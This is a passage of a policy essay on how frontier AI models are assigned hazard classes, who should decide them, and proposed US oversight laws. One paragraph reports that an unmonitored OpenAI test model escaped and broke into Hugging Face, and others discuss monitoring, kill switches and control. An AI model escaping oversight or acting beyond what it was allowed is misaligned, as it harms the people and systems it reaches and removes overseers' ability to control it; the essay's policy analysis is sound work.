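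Even then, the developer should have to show more than a low score. The exercises should include the old software that hospitals and small companies still run, because attackers will look for it. Testers should have the newest tools and a realistic token budget, since attackers' tools improve along with the defences. Someone other than the developer should also repeat the tests. Only Model A's hacking class should come down, because the software repairs are no evidence that the model is less useful to someone making a weapon.

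This makes it harder to lower a class than to raise one. Developers may object, but it should be harder, because they, unlike future victims, can ask for another review. EU law similarly keeps the duties of the upper class in force until a developer has successfully argued that its model doesn't belong there.

### If a rival's model can do the same

After a rival releases its own model, Model A is just as capable of hacking, but restricting it may do less good because a criminal who can't use Model A can use the rival's model instead.

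OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax some of the precautions for a model, and Fortune (2025) reported that this exception extends even to Critical models. The model would keep its class, so customers and regulators would still know what it can do.

If a developer may relax its precautions because a rival offers a similar model, two companies can each use the other as an excuse. A second dangerous model also adds some risk, because it may find flaws that the first one misses, and a criminal banned by one company can move to the other. Before relaxing any precautions, a developer should therefore have to show that the rival's model performs as well on the same tests and that the same people can get it without comparable safeguards. The developer should restore the precautions if the rival improves its safeguards or withdraws the model.

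OpenAI might be able to invoke the exception fairly soon. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI expects that the most advanced hacking capability won't stay with a few leading American laboratories for long. But competition doesn't always weaken precautions. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected companies, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was planning a similarly limited release of its own cybersecurity product.

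### Classes that depend on the most advanced models

Some criteria automatically lower a model's class when rivals improve. For example, a hypothetical rule might put a model in the upper class if it completes at least 80 percent as many hacking exercises as the best model on sale. If Model A completes 70 out of 100 exercises, it would leave the upper class once a rival on sale completed 88.

| | Best model completes | Upper class begins at | Model A's class |
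|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 80 | 64 | Upper |
| Next year, after a stronger rival appears | 95 | 76 | Lower |
| After the government takes that rival offline | 80 | 64 | Upper |

Model A leaves the upper class and returns to it while its capabilities stay the same. Its customers would see the class change twice and might reasonably assume that the developer had changed something.

The EU's upper class has a milder version of this fault. Model A would not drop out automatically, but a company that released an equally capable model two years later could argue that its model was no longer among the most advanced. Two models with the same hazard could then be in different classes because of their release dates.

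A moving threshold is still useful for deciding which models to test first, because people have little experience with the newest models and defenders have had little time to prepare.

A fixed baseline avoids the problem. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a better rival in 2027 won't change the result. Almost every model may eventually exceed a fixed baseline, though. If free software in 2030 gave novices as much help as Model A, Model A's class would still be accurate, but restricting the model would protect hardly anyone. The regulator could then relax the restrictions without changing the class.

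### When the developer rewrites the definitions

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, partly because it considered its old lists of future controls too rigid. The current policy no longer requires the company to show that a model is far enough from a threshold. A model with inconclusive test results could therefore get a lower class than under the 2024 policy, even if nobody had changed the model or repeated the tests.

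OpenAI announced its own rewrite of the Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after its doubts about Astra became public. Constantin reported that the company considered the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building. The framework focuses heavily on whether a model is safe to release, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI wants the new version to cover safeguards throughout training as well as release. Extending the safeguards to training is a good reason for a rewrite, and it suggests that some duties will become stricter.

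In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any major training run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework for them. OpenAI does not appear to have published that framework by early December.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the rewrite came as OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the old framework. An obvious objection is that a developer that can change a threshold can always keep its model below it.

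OpenAI did not do this with Astra's class. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it judged Astra by the existing definition of Critical and linked to its April 2025 account of the framework. But that framework had never specified the safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI had to settle them while Astra was waiting for release, when it had the strongest commercial reason to find safeguards Astra could meet.

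The April 2025 revision is more open to the objection. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium risk", according to Fortune, but the revision allowed it to release models rated High with suitable safeguards. The revision also dropped persuasion, and the blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk.

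Companies need a way to correct definitions they wrote before the models existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates among the features these policies share. One safeguard would be to apply both the old and new definitions to every model the developer has already tested or begun training. The model would keep the higher of the two classes until someone independent of the developer had accepted the reasons for the change, so stricter definitions could take effect immediately but more lenient ones would have to wait. The drawback is that a bad definition would sometimes stay in force longer than it should.

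Shared definitions would also make it harder for one company to move a threshold alone. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide capability thresholds at the end of November. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. The proposal would also limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, and those limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows.

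OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. If companies could adjust the thresholds among themselves, they could also relax them together.

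### After the weights are public

OpenAI could reserve Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a few testers because it did not give customers the weights. If testers discover next year that Model B belongs in a higher class, its developer can't restrict access in the same way, because it can remove the file from its own website but can't recall the copies already downloaded.

Reclassifying Model B would still have some value as a warning. Software companies could hurry to fix the flaws it exploits, websites could stop hosting it, and regulators could look more closely at its successors. But duties such as protecting the weights from theft would come too late.

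A rough calculation suggests how much more careful the first classification of an open model needs to be. Suppose testers discover an error after one month, and criminals would find each model useful for three years if they kept access. Model A's developer restricts access immediately, so criminals get one month of use. With Model B, which is open, they get 36 months. If misuse is steady and equally harmful with either model, the chance of under-classifying Model B must be 36 times smaller for the expected harm to be the same. A developer willing to accept a 10 percent chance of error for Model A should accept only about 0.3 percent for Model B.

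The real ratio would depend on how quickly better models replaced Model B and how soon testers noticed the error. No current test can reduce the doubt about a capable model to 0.3 percent, so a developer that plans to publish the weights should use precautionary classification whenever a model comes near a threshold. It should also allow for the better tools and larger token budgets that people will likely have in the years copies remain in use.

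The developer could instead offer such a model through its own servers for the first six months and publish the weights only if no serious hazard appeared. Researchers and small companies that want to run the model privately would have to wait, so the delay makes little sense for models clearly far below any threshold. For a model near a threshold, six months of supervised use would give testers time to find mistakes while the developer could still restrict access.

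## Who should have the final say on a model's class?

Someone has to settle a model's class when people disagree about the same evidence. Suppose a model enters a hacking class when it "can find and exploit unknown flaws in ordinary business software". Model A succeeded in 14 of the 20 exercises. Its developer argues that this doesn't show the ability because the exercises used unusually small programs, but an outside tester thinks it does. The table compares four ways to decide whose view prevails.

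| | The developer decides by its own criteria | The developer applies public criteria and a regulator can overrule it | An accredited third party decides or confirms | A regulator decides before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Best | Good at first; the regulator knows what it can demand | Depends on access | Depends on access and on staff who can use it |
| Incentives | Favour a low class | Favour a low class unless a penalty is likely | Favour keeping the client | Favour avoiding blame, or pleasing the government |
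| Speed | Fastest | Fast, but corrections may come late | Adds a review | Adds a review, and perhaps a queue |
| Staff | The developer's own | Enough officials to check some models | Enough evaluators for every covered model | Enough officials for every covered model |
| Secrecy | The developer chooses what to reveal | The regulator can see more than the public | A contract may limit what the evaluator reveals | The government may hide even the criteria |
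| Accountability | Mainly to owners and customers | A court can review the regulator's decision | The accrediting body can remove the evaluator | A court can review the decision if the law requires reasons |

The developer knows most about Model A under every arrangement, so the others can decide well only if they can get at its evidence.

### Leaving it to the developer

A developer can act on evidence that nobody else has seen yet. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day of reaching them, which no outside body could have done. Developers also sometimes choose the less profitable option. In November, OpenAI said it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Governments may also have less to contribute. A Semafor columnist argues in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that the private sector knows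 far more about AI safety than government does.

Nobody can correct the class when the developer's interest does win. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also recommends measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce. The first change would stop leadership from overruling the group for commercial reasons, though the group's members would still be leaders of the company. The second would move the final say from the developer to an outside enforcer.

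Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called in July for regulation and "not self-certification", according to EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Her witness, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, said that no other field answers massive safety and national security concerns with paperwork. Laser makers certify their own products and chemical suppliers classify most of theirs, so his claim is too strong as a general description of safety law, but those companies apply public criteria, while AI developers write their own.

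### Public criteria and a regulator who can overrule

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal that names no author, would no longer let developers set the criteria. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and several defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to set and publish hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

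Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that build the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether each model's safeguards match its risk. The proposal's case for a common scale is that without one, regulators can't set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts have more trouble deciding who is liable. Its case for on-site examiners is that a review after an incident comes too late to prevent the harm. The Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories for a similar reason.

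The proposal bases its scale on both nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. Nuclear categories rate hazards while biosafety levels rate precautions, so the agencies would have to decide whether good safeguards can lower a model's level. The proposal also doesn't specify who assigns a model to a level or how a developer could appeal. Six months may be enough to agree on descriptions of each level, but probably not to develop conclusive tests of whether a model fits one. Novices in the biology trial worked for eight weeks, and the result still didn't establish how much AI had helped them.

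The advocacy group ARI proposes a similar division of work in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The federal government would set binding standards for each developer's safety framework, and government examiners would check that the developer follows them. ARI accepts that much of the technical expertise is inside the companies, and it wants developers to inform the standards but not to set them alone.

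Public criteria can go out of date. An agency might write a hacking threshold for models that work alone, but a year later the main danger might come from hundreds of models working together. If changing the threshold takes an act of Congress, developers could comply with the old one for years. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), relies on standards that change over time, and ARI's standards would also be revised repeatedly. Australia's government announced a similar plan in November. Companies would have to respond to updated standards, and a new regulator would enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a draft bill or any thresholds.

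Legislators could make revision easier by setting the harms and duties in law and letting an agency update the tests. For instance, a statute could list "help for novices in making a known biological weapon", and the agency could decide each year which tests show that a model provides such help. The agency could also loosen tests quickly, though, so looser tests should take effect only after independent approval, as with a developer's own definitions.

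### When does under-classification pay?

A regulator who can overrule a class after the fact relies partly on deterrence. Suppose the correct class would delay Model A's release and cost its developer $500 million. The developer has an annual turnover of $40 billion and faces a maximum fine of 3 percent, or $1.2 billion. If it cares only about money, under-classification pays when:

chance of a fine × size of the fine < cost of the correct class

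The developer breaks even when the chance of a fine is 500/1,200, or about 42 percent. At a 30 percent chance, the expected fine is $360 million, so the developer gains $140 million on average by choosing the lower class. At 60 percent, the expected fine is $720 million, so the developer loses $220 million on average.

Deterrence depends on the chance that the developer pays the full fine, which is smaller than the chance that someone notices the error. Suppose the regulator notices 80 percent of deliberate errors, can prove 70 percent of those, and imposes the full fine in 70 percent of the proven cases. The developer then has a 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 39 percent, chance of paying the full fine, so even this rather effective regulator wouldn't quite deter it.

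The result also changes with the penalty:

| What happens to a developer that is caught | Under-classification pays if the chance is below |
|---|---|
| It pays the full $1.2 billion | 42% |
| It pays half the maximum fine | 83% |
| It pays the full fine and then bears the $500 million delay anyway | 29% |
| It pays the full fine and loses $800 million in business | 25% |
| It pays $1 million, California's maximum for one violation | 100% |

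In the last row, the developer saves $499 million even if it is certain to pay the fine. A race between companies can make a larger fine ineffective too. If finishing second would cost the developer $2 billion, a fine of $1.2 billion wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

Reputation gives the developer another reason to be honest, as the fourth row shows, but it's hard to predict how strong that reason is. Some customers may avoid a company that hid a hazard, while others may care only about performance. Liability could cost much more than a fine if the model contributes to a disaster, and a developer could also lose profits in a lawsuit. However, a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so a small developer may have little to fear from causing a very large loss.

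Most importantly, the sum assumes that the developer knows the correct class. Boeing's engineers put MCAS in the wrong class because they misjudged how pilots would react, and a larger fine would not have corrected that mistake. Heavy fines for knowing misconduct can encourage ignorance, because a developer that avoids a difficult test knows less that could be used against it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would partly address this by also penalising companies that recklessly disregard warning signs, although its penalties mainly concern defence work.

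The benefit of examiners goes beyond deterrence. Doubling the chance of a fine from 30 to 60 percent deters the developer as much as doubling the fine to $2.4 billion, but examiners who double the chance of detection would also find honest mistakes, possibly before anyone gets hurt.

### Evaluators whom the developer pays

Under the third arrangement, an outside evaluator would confirm or choose Model A's class. Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders now lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Several proposals would use private evaluators to judge these claims.

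Cantwell's framework of 7 October, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), combines public standards with private audits. MeriTalk reports that NIST would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that developers meet them before releasing covered models. Government and independent experts would also test the models continuously, and developers would have to give them the access they need.

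California has done more to build a market for evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law creating a framework for independent verification organisations and another creating a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. A report he commissioned recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). With baseline standards, auditors could dispute a developer's thresholds as well as its results.

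Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, prefers private verification to government licensing. In his 2025 proposal, developers could choose to seek certification from private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, they would get some protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Releases wouldn't all have to wait for one agency, and the private bodies could adopt new tests without waiting for legislators. But protection from lawsuits would also weaken a developer's financial incentive to get the class right, so the certificate would have to be reliable enough to make up for that.

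An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to agree with the developer. This could be a bigger problem in AI than in most industries because evaluators have so few potential clients. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, estimates that this requirement would cover roughly five companies. If an evaluator worked for two of them at the same price, a single unwelcome finding could lose it a client and half its income from this work.

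Accreditation can discourage lenient classification, because a lenient evaluator could lose its licence and with it every client, but only if someone checks the evaluator's results. California's report is already concerned with keeping audits from becoming "regulatory theater", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). A better remedy is for the regulator to choose the evaluator and collect the fee from the developer, so that the developer can't pick whichever evaluator is likely to assign a lower class. For models near a threshold, the regulator could assign two evaluators who work separately. Model A would then have two independent classifications to compare, as a chemical sold by two suppliers does.

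Choosing evaluators this way works only if qualified ones exist. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that OpenAI's proposal needs evaluation methods, threshold definitions and certified assessors that don't yet exist. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, also argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. ARI would therefore start with government examiners and let accredited private verifiers assist them only once there is a robust market of verifiers that can resist capture by the companies they check.

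### Permission before release

Gottheimer's preferred alternative is the American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them and before releasing substantial modifications. They would also hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

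A pre-release review catches under-classified models before customers get them, whether the developer made an honest mistake or misclassified the model deliberately. It also delays models whose developers classified them correctly. If each day of delay costs Model A's developer $5 million, a 60-day review costs $300 million, whether or not the class changes.

Regulators may not have enough people to do these reviews well. The number they need depends heavily on how often companies must resubmit updated models. Suppose a review takes six specialists 21 working days, and each specialist works 220 days a year. If five companies each submit two models a year, the regulator needs about six specialists. If each company submits a substantial update every month, it needs about 34, plus more for busy periods. Governments can afford 34 people, but they would need specialists with the kind of expertise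 that AI companies pay extremely well for.

ARI proposes giving a national laboratory special hiring and pay powers. In its scenario, a developer gives notice 45 days before it intends to use a new model internally. Examiners who already work at the company have followed the model for months, so the notice doesn't surprise them. The laboratory then sends a separate team to test the model, including specialists who examine the same hazard at every covered company. Those specialists could notice, for example, that one developer's hacking tests were much easier than everyone else's. This plan would make better use of scarce experts, but they would still have to be willing to work for the government.

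Legislators also have to decide what happens when the regulator runs out of time. Gottheimer's bill would let the developer release the model if the government misses its deadline, so a shortage of staff would return the final say to the developer. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would create a federal AI department and make companies suspend advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A slow regulator could then stop the whole industry, including companies whose models pose no serious hazard. As a compromise, the law could allow a restricted release after a missed deadline while the review continues, since the developer can still withdraw functions. That option should not apply to downloadable models such as Model B.

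The power to block a model can also be used for political ends. An administration could give a critic's model a high hazard class, or hurry a supporter's model through. Even an honest decision will look suspicious if the government hides its reasons. The current federal review does little to ease that suspicion, because neither the administration nor the companies have to publish results or even reveal who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

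De Mooy accepts that the government can reasonably review advanced models before release, but distinguishes a governance process from discretion. A process has published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and someone accountable for them, whereas discretion rests on relationships and often politics. Legislators could require written reasons and a quick appeal to a court, with secret evidence shown to the judge in private. Anthropic's draft bill relies on registered evaluators and a court order. Involving a judge would make arbitrary decisions harder, but hearings take time and the judge may know little about AI.

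A regulator also needs milder powers than a shutdown. Rasser (2026) argues for them in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, written after the government's order took two of the most capable American models offline in June. If Model A's class were in doubt, the regulator could first require better security for the weights, then restrict the model's hacking functions, and withdraw the whole model only if those steps failed. Officials with these powers would less often have to choose between ignoring a danger and cutting off 50,000 businesses.

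On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a mix of private and public checks. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), independent testers would assess models, the government could block unsafe ones, and evaluators inside the companies would have "employee-like access". Companies would also have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. He wants development to slow enough for safety work to keep up, but considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. Covering internal use is important because a review that begins shortly before public release would have come too late for the break-in at Hugging Face.

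### Where the proposals stand

None of these federal proposals was law in early December 2026. Several are outlines without bill text, so they don't fully specify how disputed classes would be settled.

| Proposal | Who would write the criteria? | Who would check or decide? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | Federal examiners would check safeguards; no rule for disputes over a class | Outline |
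| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Independent auditors, before release | Outline |
| FRONTIER Act | Largely the developer, in its own framework | Auditors, plus a licensed verification organisation for the largest companies | In the House; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department, with defence and intelligence officials | The NSA, before release | In House committees |
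| California's report | The state | Independent verifiers; the state could order an emergency shutdown | Recommendations |
| Amodei's outline | Not settled | Independent testers; the government could block a model | Outline |

An emergency power doesn't require a hazard class. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At that rate, the penalty would match the $500 million delay in the example after 25 days. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test of an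 unreleased model.

Congress also has to decide which government has the final say. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wants a single federal law that overrides state rules, because he considers a patchwork costly and confusing. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties on audits, incident reporting and openness about risks. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published an outline in November that would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to Politico, cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A single federal standard would spare Model A's developer from having the model classed differently in different states, but if the standard were too lenient, California couldn't correct it.

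The Senate has not agreed on a comprehensive bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, then pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senators left for the election recess without advancing a package. Democrats won both houses in November but were still debating whether to create a special AI committee. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, opposes creating one but hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

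President Trump, who maintains that AI needs little regulation, can veto a bill. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, while overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If all 56 Democratic senators and all of the House's 259 or more Democrats voted for the bill, supporters would still need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

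Wiblin thinks narrower measures, including whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and kill switches, might attract enough votes. These would give the government more information about dangerous models and perhaps a way to stop one, but developers would still choose their models' classes.
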